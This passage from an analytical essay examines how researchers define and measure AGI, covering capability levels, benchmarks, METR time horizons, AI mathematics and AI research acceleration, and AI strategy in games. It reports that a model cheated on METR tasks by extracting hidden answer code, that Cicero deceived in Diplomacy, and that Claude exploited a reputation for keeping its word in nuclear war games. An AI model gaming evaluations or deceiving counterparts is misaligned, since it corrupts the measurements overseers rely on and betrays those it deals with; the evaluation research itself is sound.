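Of the three senses of "non-specialised", this measure best fits the ability to learn, but it is a poor guide to a system's power. A government that fears a system able to design weapons has little reason to care whether it learned from a hundred textbooks or a hundred million. Learning efficiency matters to that government mainly for forecasting, because a system that learns quickly may soon acquire skills nobody trained it for.

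### Separate grades for breadth and performance

Morris and colleagues grade systems by level of performance and classify them as narrow or general. Narrow systems handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. From the second level upwards, Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare its English prose with that of fluent, literate people. The examples below show how they classified systems in 2023.

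| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | Median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
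| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

"Levels of AGI" defines AGI as a range of levels. It rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" in 2023, but suggests that most earlier definitions correspond best to "Competent AGI". Carlsmith's standard of outperforming the best humans corresponds to the fifth level, though it covers only tasks that give power.

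A general system has to reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks, how many, or whether some are compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also want a "living" benchmark that testers can keep adding tasks to. A single ordinary task that people can typically do and a system can't would show that the system falls short of a level, so any claim that it has reached the level would depend on nobody having found such a task.

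Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose graded levels of generality for AI agents. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as either present or absent. The objection seems right, because a program that drafts contracts, checks them and negotiates changes is broader than AlphaFold but much narrower than ChatGPT, so it fits poorly in either category.

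People can also disagree about who should update a scheme that has no fixed test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with treating breadth explicitly but notes that there is no established procedure for changing its levels or benchmarks. It adds that these choices remain tied to Google DeepMind, which is itself trying to build AGI.

### A score borrowed from human psychology

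In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues name the abilities that AGI requires, which Morris and colleagues had declined to do. They define AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To test this, they adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on test results. They divide cognition into ten domains worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

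| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

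These scores are dated, because OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, but the individual rows are still informative. Nearly two-thirds of the 30-point improvement came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. The score for long-term memory storage, which includes keeping to a user's corrections over time and remembering the context of past events, did not improve.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth, so speed, which includes reaction time and moving a mouse pointer accurately, counts as much as reasoning. Someone interested in scientific research or political strategy would be unlikely to choose those weights.

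People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, so a short test can give some indication of abilities it doesn't measure. A machine's abilities need not be linked in this way, which is a further problem with using human tests. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues review older criticisms of intelligence testing, including that psychologists validate the tests by comparing them with other intelligence tests. They also stress that correlated scores don't prove that a single general ability causes them. A defender can sensibly reply that the AGI score is just a convenient summary of ten results, but this weakens the claim that a score of 100% would amount to general intelligence in any deeper sense.

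Burnell and colleagues also divide cognition into ten parts, but they don't add up the scores. Under their procedure, an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education do the same tasks, and the result for each part is the share of people the system outperforms. The tasks should be private so that a developer can't train on the answers, and an independent party should check the results. They acknowledge that researchers still lack good tests of learning, attention, social cognition and a system's awareness of its own limits.

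### The missing tests of strategy and persuasion

None of these four measures directly tests strategy or persuasion. Legg and Hutter's formula includes environments that require both, but it combines the results into a single total, which doesn't show how an agent did in those environments. Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns, without specifying whether it learns to run a campaign or solve a puzzle. Hendrycks and colleagues test planning and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. A good strategist needs planning and a good negotiator needs theory of mind, but a person can have both and still be poor at strategy or persuasion.

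Morris and colleagues call it controversial to include tests of dangerous abilities, such as persuasion and deception, in a benchmark for artificial general intelligence. They lean towards including them because most of these skills also have good uses. They recommend running such tests in isolated settings, but worry that publishing them would help malicious developers train systems for those abilities. They do not propose a benchmark themselves.

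The omission arises because the measures' designers wanted to know how closely a machine resembles a capable mind, and people with capable minds are not always powerful. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that they measure human-level cognition, not the specialised know-how that has economic value. A system could score 100% on their test and be no better at war or diplomacy than a well-educated adult with no experience of either.

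### Jagged profiles

A system has a jagged profile if its abilities are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. When two systems have different profiles, which one ranks higher can depend on how their scores are combined. Suppose testers grade two hypothetical systems, A and B, on the five domains in Carlsmith's list, where each score is the percentage of skilled adults the system outperforms.

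| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | 95 | 75 |
| Engineering | 95 | 75 |
| Strategy | 90 | 75 |
| Persuasion | 30 | 75 |
| Hacking | 90 | 75 |
| Arithmetic mean | 80 | 75 |
| Geometric mean | about 74 | 75 |
| Minimum | 30 | 75 |

A has the higher arithmetic mean, because its high scores elsewhere make up for its low score at persuasion. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, penalises low scores more heavily. B's geometric mean is slightly higher than A's, but A would lead if it scored 33 at persuasion instead of 30. B has a much higher minimum, which counts only a system's worst score.

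These rules rest on different assumptions about whether strength in one domain can replace strength in another. If A's owner can hire a good negotiator, the low persuasion score matters little and the arithmetic mean is a fair summary. If the system has to run an organisation without human help, a failed negotiation might undo its other work, so the minimum is more appropriate. An owner who only wants the best available scientist can ignore all three and look at the highest score.

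Percentiles are also poorly suited to averaging. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of professional engineers may require a much larger gain in ability than moving from the 30th to the 35th, but both moves add five points.

Sorting systems into levels still requires a choice of rule. A reaches the 90th percentile in four of the five domains. If four out of five counts as "most", A is an Expert system and B is only Competent. If a system has to reach its level in all five, A drops to Emerging, below B. Morris and colleagues don't specify the required share, so their scheme allows either result.

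*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses the minimum rule to define levels of ability. It sets a threshold for every family of tasks, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and a system has to clear all of them. Within each family, only the system's worst result counts. GPT-5 would do badly under a rule like this. Its ten scores add up to 57%, but its zero for storing long-term memories makes both their minimum and their geometric mean zero.

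A system with a jagged profile will probably be far above human level at many things by the time its weakest ability reaches human level. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AGI to be superhuman on many tasks already. Such a system would therefore pass the every-domain test very late and the some-domain test early, perhaps while it still needed a good deal of help.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

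In September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, then declared that "AGI has arrived". Since neither gave a definition, AGI Society compared Astra's published results with a range of tests that researchers had proposed.

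The most striking evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, which continues Chollet's work. It puts the player in unfamiliar interactive environments with no written instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% in one version of the test and 99.9% in another. On 96% of levels, it also needed fewer actions than the median person in ARC Prize's comparison group, which is the kind of efficiency Chollet wanted to measure.

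The two scores come from the same model and differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game, prompts it for an action and passes the action back. ARC Prize obtained the lower score with its standard harness, which treats models from all companies alike, and the higher score with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. A model that loses its earlier reasoning can't build on it and presumably has to reconstruct the rules from the record of play.

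The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the higher score is more relevant to what Astra can do with software that suits it. Burnell and colleagues' advice to test whole systems supports that use of the higher score. Morris and colleagues noticed a similar gap in 2023. They rated DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but thought it might be only Competent in ordinary use, because most people couldn't write prompts that brought out its best work.

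The higher score is strong evidence that Astra can learn new games quickly, so it supports the claim that Astra is non-specialised, but only in the sense of being able to learn. A sceptic who followed Chollet would still want to know how much Astra practised on similar puzzles during training. ARC Prize also warns that a near-perfect result on the benchmark would not prove that a system is AGI.

Astra's other results are uneven. OpenAI's figures, as AGI Society lists them, range from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. The benchmarks have no common human baseline, so these scores alone don't show how uneven Astra's abilities are relative to people's. A score of 41% could be outstanding if experts manage 30%, or poor if they all manage 100%. Astra may well be a Competent AGI on the scale that Morris and colleagues use, but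 showing it would require comparing Astra with skilled adults on most kinds of cognitive work.

To count as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, Astra would need full marks in every domain, including long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. Preserving a line of reasoning during one game is much easier than remembering a colleague's preferences for a year. AGI Society noted that Astra had not been directly tested on some of the dimensions researchers have proposed. Its summary of the areas tested includes science, software engineering, cybersecurity and professional work, but not strategy or persuasion.

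It is also unclear which system the claims describe. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model generated the proof and that Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. Someone who treats a company's models as one collection, similar to Drexler's services, could credit OpenAI with both achievements, but that would be a claim about OpenAI's systems as a whole.

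The dispute would be testable under a proposal by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited this list in his response to Huang. A system could fail two tasks completely and still pass, so even this demanding test is more lenient than the minimum rule.

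### General relative to what?

A more basic objection is that no system is general without qualification. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a claim of generality is undefined until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each occurs, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. The objection applies to people too, who are good at the tasks their environment and culture have prepared them for but poor at large-scale arithmetic.

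Majumdar also considers the reply that a general system could solve any problem. Some problems are provably impossible for any computer to solve in all cases, so the set of tasks has to leave them out. The definition then depends mostly on how the set is restricted.

Legg and Hutter's measure includes every computable environment, but it still involves a choice about how much each one counts. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter show that changing the language alters any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, and they expect that number to be small for reasonable languages. But a shift of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

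Majumdar also draws a stronger conclusion, that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's generality. This depends on what "small" means. If the new mix replaces 1% of the old tasks with ones the system always fails, the system's average score falls by at most one percentage point, so only a system that had barely passed would now fail. The danger is greater if every task changes slightly, since a system may do well on familiar wording but much worse when someone rephrases the question.

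He also argues that no computer program could correctly determine, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. Testers can still gather good evidence about how one particular system performs on a stated set of tasks.

The relativity of generality is a serious problem for anyone who announces AGI without saying what it covers, as Brockman and Huang did, but less so for a definition that names its tasks and gives a reason for choosing them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that Morris and colleagues set out to provide a neutral common language but ended up judging which tasks people value. A list of tasks that grant power contains such a judgement from the start, but critics can test it against evidence about companies, armies and governments.

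## Scientific research and engineering

Researchers have tested AI on science and engineering far more than on strategy or persuasion, but no single test shows whether a system outperforms the best humans. The best scientists rarely work on the same problem with the same equipment, and their colleagues may need years to decide how much a discovery matters. Testers usually compare AI with professionals they can hire for a few hours or days.

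Carlsmith's standard implies a harder comparison, between a system working almost unaided and a leading research group or engineering firm, over the months or years a serious project takes. The system wouldn't have to do better at every step. Even if it were mediocre at choosing problems, it might discover more by testing a thousand ideas for every one its rival tested. But one weak step can waste the rest, for example if the system runs flawless experiments on a question that doesn't matter.

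### The steps, and which ones need hands

Suppose a team wants batteries that charge quickly in the cold. It has to choose a question, such as which part of the battery slows down first, and form a hypothesis about why. It designs an experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong, runs it, and judges whether the result is real and worth pursuing. Engineers then design a battery pack that uses the discovery, build it, test it and maintain it. Maintenance includes working out why packs from one factory fail after three years.

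Choosing, hypothesising, designing and judging are mostly mental work, but an AI system needs robots or people to mix the chemicals and assemble the cells, and later to build the production line, crush and overheat sample packs, and replace faulty parts. In mathematics and software, almost every step happens on paper or on a computer, and AI research needs many chips but little manual work. Most of the evidence comes from these fields, so it is a poor guide to how AI would do at the battery project.

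### How ammonia gave Germany and BASF power

In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia in the laboratory from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air. Ammonia is the raw material for nitrogen fertiliser and, after conversion to nitric acid, for explosives. The chemical company BASF took over the process and assigned Carl Bosch to scale it up. His colleagues ran thousands of trials to find a cheap catalyst, and he had to redesign the reactor because hot, compressed hydrogen weakened its steel walls until they burst.

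BASF opened its synthetic ammonia factory at Oppau in 1913. The following year, the British blockade began to cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrate it had relied on for explosives. Synthetic ammonia helped Germany keep fighting for four years, and BASF had a product that its competitors couldn't yet make.

Haber's discovery of how to synthesise ammonia gave nobody much power until Bosch could produce it by the tonne. A brilliant AI chemist might have proposed the reaction, and perhaps the catalyst, much sooner, but someone would still have had to build the reactors and find out why they burst.

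### METR's time horizons

The most widely cited measure of AI's technical ability is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and estimates the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

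METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, P(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which that chance is one half), and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, since 1/(1 + 4/16) = 0.8.

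The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon is how long the work takes people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the hired professionals have about five years' experience on average and know little about the project beforehand. An agent that matches them is therefore comparable to a capable new contractor, which is well below Carlsmith's standard. Succeeding "half the time" is also an average, and reliability varies a lot between tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

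On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Testers need many tasks both shorter and longer than the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and METR was running out of tasks hard enough for agents to fail. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people 8 hours or longer.

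With so few long tasks, statistical choices that used to matter little can now change the measured horizon. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Cheating has since made horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating.

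METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

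These figures apply mainly to computer work with a clear measure of success. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Newer models may do better.

### Hundreds of mathematical results at once

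On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes a fixed procedure for most of them, averaging about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions include a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture and a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, which a person edited for readability.

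According to the tally in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems the model attempted. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single exception. Most were general proofs, so the model can't have succeeded mainly by searching for exceptions.

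OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error had invalidated one argument and two other papers relied on that argument, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in advanced mathematics.

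About 42% of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. This is strong evidence that the conclusions follow, but someone still has to check that the statement in Lean matches the problem mathematicians wanted to solve. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the new results.

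A similar issue had already affected OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the solution's Lean proof didn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, while OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

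Mathematicians have to read the papers for the other 58%, and some are very hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up a favourite problem and found the paper unintelligible. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have sent it "straight into the bin". A proof that no expert understands can still be correct, but it is of little use to other researchers.

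Checkers also have to establish that a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers said GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed. A year later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* made much stronger claims, presenting ten results on long-standing problems, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes also accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

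OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment, because the model is unreleased and OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat OpenAI's claim as unverified until others can reproduce the results. His doubt is about how much help the model had, which matters for automation even if every proof is correct.

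On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. The first proves a conjecture about how waves concentrate. The second disproves the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that OpenAI produced Lean versions of both proofs, each a day after the original. The third result concerns whether the theories behind particle physics are mathematically sound. OpenAI has withheld this 1,147-page proof while five physicists examine it.

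Two of the people who proposed the exponential time hypothesis are helping to check the claimed refutation. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, they have stressed that their participation doesn't certify the result. If the refutation holds up, an AI system will have overturned an assumption experts had held for 27 years. Genewein and colleagues also list a candidate refutation by Anthropic's Claude, so more than one company's systems may have this ability.

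### Porting Bun to another language

Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging programs written in JavaScript. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which catches more memory errors before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and he estimated that a small team of engineers would need a full year to rewrite it. According to Genewein and colleagues, the rewrite took under two weeks.

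A year may have been optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because other engineers keep adding features to the old version that the new one then has to add too.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. But outsiders can check part of the result. Willison (2026) searched his copy of Anthropic's coding program, found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun, and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

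The job suited an AI system unusually well. Engineers had already designed Bun, and the port was meant to change its behaviour as little as possible. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so the same tests worked on both versions and could show where the new code went wrong. The port is therefore evidence about building and testing, but provides little evidence of whether an AI system could have designed Bun. Maintenance is also uncertain. Sumner reports 11 rounds of security review since the port, but an AI tool did those too, and problems in large programs can take years to appear.

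AI systems have also done some design work. Genewein and colleagues mention faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to the circuits of production chips. A computer can score candidates for both quickly, so a system can try huge numbers and keep the best. The design of a bridge or a medical device is much harder to score because some faults appear only in use.

### Laboratory science

Evidence from laboratory science is more limited. Genewein and colleagues mention AI agents that propose new uses for existing drugs and compare the proposals in a kind of tournament.

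That covers forming hypotheses and a first round of judging them. Researchers still have to test each drug in cells, animals and patients, and no program can check the answer the way Lean checks a proof. A hypothesis that wins the tournament may be wrong, and it can take years to find out.

### AI research

An AI system that is good at AI research could help to build later systems with the abilities it lacks, and those systems might then speed up the research further. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. If research went twice as fast for a year, the computing needed would fall to about a ninth. They also warn that obstacles could slow this process long before it accelerates out of control.

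*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, summarises figures OpenAI published for November on how well its agents do research tasks that its staff give them. Agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and testing. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, so the trend doesn't measure ability alone.

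On these tasks, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is under four hours, compared with about forty hours in METR's latest tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data like these that benchmarks greatly exaggerate AI's ability to do real work, because their designers need tasks that a computer can score. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

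Naam is right that METR's horizons don't transfer directly to a research laboratory. But the comparison is rough, since the two sets of tasks differ and OpenAI's staff choose what to hand over. An agent that fails half of its assignments can also be very useful if its work is quick to check. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that the staff find the agents useful.

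Anthropic's progress has had closer outside scrutiny. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's work. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, had earlier estimated this from Anthropic's published statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and says that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The table compares his estimate with others. Its figures from METR's assessment come from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

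| Speed-up | What it describes | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Anthropic's progress, without its newest unreleased models | Anthropic |
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Progress since October 2025 on Anthropic's index of test results, with those models | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | Overall progress on well-defined tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | METR |
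| More than 2 times | One researcher's output with coding agents | Kwa |
| Up to 12 times | How much faster employees thought they worked | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |

METR's overall estimate deserves the most weight because it draws on several kinds of evidence from inside the company. METR considered the staff polls very weak, and one person working faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and thought that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain how long it had lasted.

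The public can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. The acceleration is also much less obvious in released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump and otherwise steady progress. The estimate therefore depends partly on systems that outsiders can't test.

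Still, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic in May, concluding that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its claims about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and imprecise staff survey.

AI can double the pace of research without doing half of it by itself. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use Claude mainly as an assistant. OpenAI's staff say that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind its recent models, although one specialist in the early stage of training credited an AI agent with important ideas.

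METR found similar results in November, when it asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems that a computer marks automatically, but they have no automatic way to judge whether a research direction is promising.

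### Hacking

AI's performance at hacking, which is on Carlsmith's fuller list, is also hard to compare with that of humans. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that AI, without human help, found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them.

The number suggests that AI can search a large program for weaknesses at a scale few human teams could match. But it doesn't show how many of the flaws the best human experts would have found, or how well AI would do against a defended network. METR's time horizons don't measure either, because they combine cybersecurity with software engineering and machine learning.

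### Where AI is ahead of the best humans

AI systems are probably ahead of the best mathematicians at proving precisely stated theorems across many fields. Even if only half of the October results with Lean proofs answer the original questions, that would be nearly 80 results from almost every area of mathematics. Specialists can still compete on individual problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out their own milestone result when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

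Pure mathematics usually gives little direct power, though, so this may not satisfy Carlsmith's condition. Software is more clearly a source of power. AI systems can rewrite a large program faster than any human team if good tests already exist, and they can search through designs faster when a computer can score them. But it isn't clear that their code is better than the best engineers' code.

People remain better at choosing questions and judging which results matter. OpenAI's own researchers believe this, although one of them doubted this would last long. People also chose the task in both the mathematics and the Bun port. They still have to do most of the physical work, or build and supervise the machines that do it.

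Published tests provide little evidence about whether a system can plan laboratory experiments over many months, design reliable hardware or maintain a product for years. The tasks that recent models can finish in METR's tests take a person about a working week, which is short for a research project. Testing a system on the battery project would require a laboratory, a factory and several years, and the system would be obsolete by the end.

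## Business, political and military strategy

Strategy means choosing a long-term course of action with incomplete information, when other people will respond to it. A chief executive who cuts prices to drive out a competitor has to guess how much cash the competitor has and whether it will match the cut. It may take a year or more to find out whether the decision was right.

Strategy differs from planning a task because it involves opponents. A builder scheduling the construction of a bridge may face floods and late deliveries, but not a rival trying to ruin the schedule. Strategy also differs from forecasting. A forecaster estimates how likely a strike is, while a strategist decides whether to offer the workers more money. A good strategist needs both planning and forecasting skills, but also has to think of the options and decide what to give up. Strategic awareness, which means having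 a model of the world that represents the effects of gaining or losing power, is distinct from skill at strategy, because a system could have it and still choose badly.

### How the three kinds differ

Business strategists get more feedback than political or military ones. They see sales figures daily and can compare their company with thousands of similar ones. A political party gets an election result every few years, and that result depends on the economy and the candidates as well as the party's strategy. An army may go decades without a major war to test its strategy.

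Secrecy is greatest in military strategy. Companies hide their plans, but many have to publish accounts. Politicians bargain in private, but they have to announce much of what they intend. Commanders hide almost everything and also feed the enemy false information, so a military strategist has to work with evidence that the enemy has falsified.

Business, political and military strategy also require different resources to carry out. Business strategy mostly requires money, and an owner can give an AI system a bank account. Political strategy requires votes, offices and loyal colleagues. Military strategy requires troops and someone with the authority to command them, so an AI system's campaign plan would have no effect unless a general adopted it. An AI system can therefore carry out its own strategy most easily in business, and testers have already let some systems run small shops.

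### No agreed best strategist

Suppose a chief executive gets 60% of major decisions right. With a standard statistical test, an observer would need about 200 decisions to have a good chance of distinguishing that record from the 50% expected from coin-flipping, which would take a century at two major decisions a year.

People also disagree about which decisions were right. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, point out that Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple but failed at NeXT, a rather similar company. They add that even in hindsight it can be hard to tell success from failure, as with Jack Welch, who ran General Electric for two decades.

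Unlike top chess players, the best strategists don't compete often under the same rules, so strategy has no world champion. It is therefore unclear whom a system would have to beat to meet Carlsmith's standard of outperforming the best humans. Researchers use substitutes that produce more results, faster, such as board games, simulated crises, small businesses and forecasting contests.

### Cicero and Diplomacy

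In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate program for choosing moves, played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes work on Diplomacy as showing both impressive negotiation and a troubling tendency to deceive.

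Diplomacy has most of the elements of strategy, including rivals who respond and hide their intentions. But every player can see the whole board and knows every legal move, whereas a foreign minister often has to discover what moves are possible. A game also ends within hours or days, so a program can practise against itself as often as its developers like. And Cicero was narrow AI, since it could only play Diplomacy.

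### Language models in nuclear crises

General-purpose language models can now play war games without being built for them. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, described only in words, that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model that this was an accident.

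The tournament had 21 games, three of which pitted a model against itself. The other 18 came out as follows.

| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

Claude built a reputation for doing what it announced and then exploited it. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained when it had no deadline, and its opponents learned that they could pressure it. When a deadline meant that restraint would lead to defeat, it escalated suddenly against opponents that expected it to hold back.

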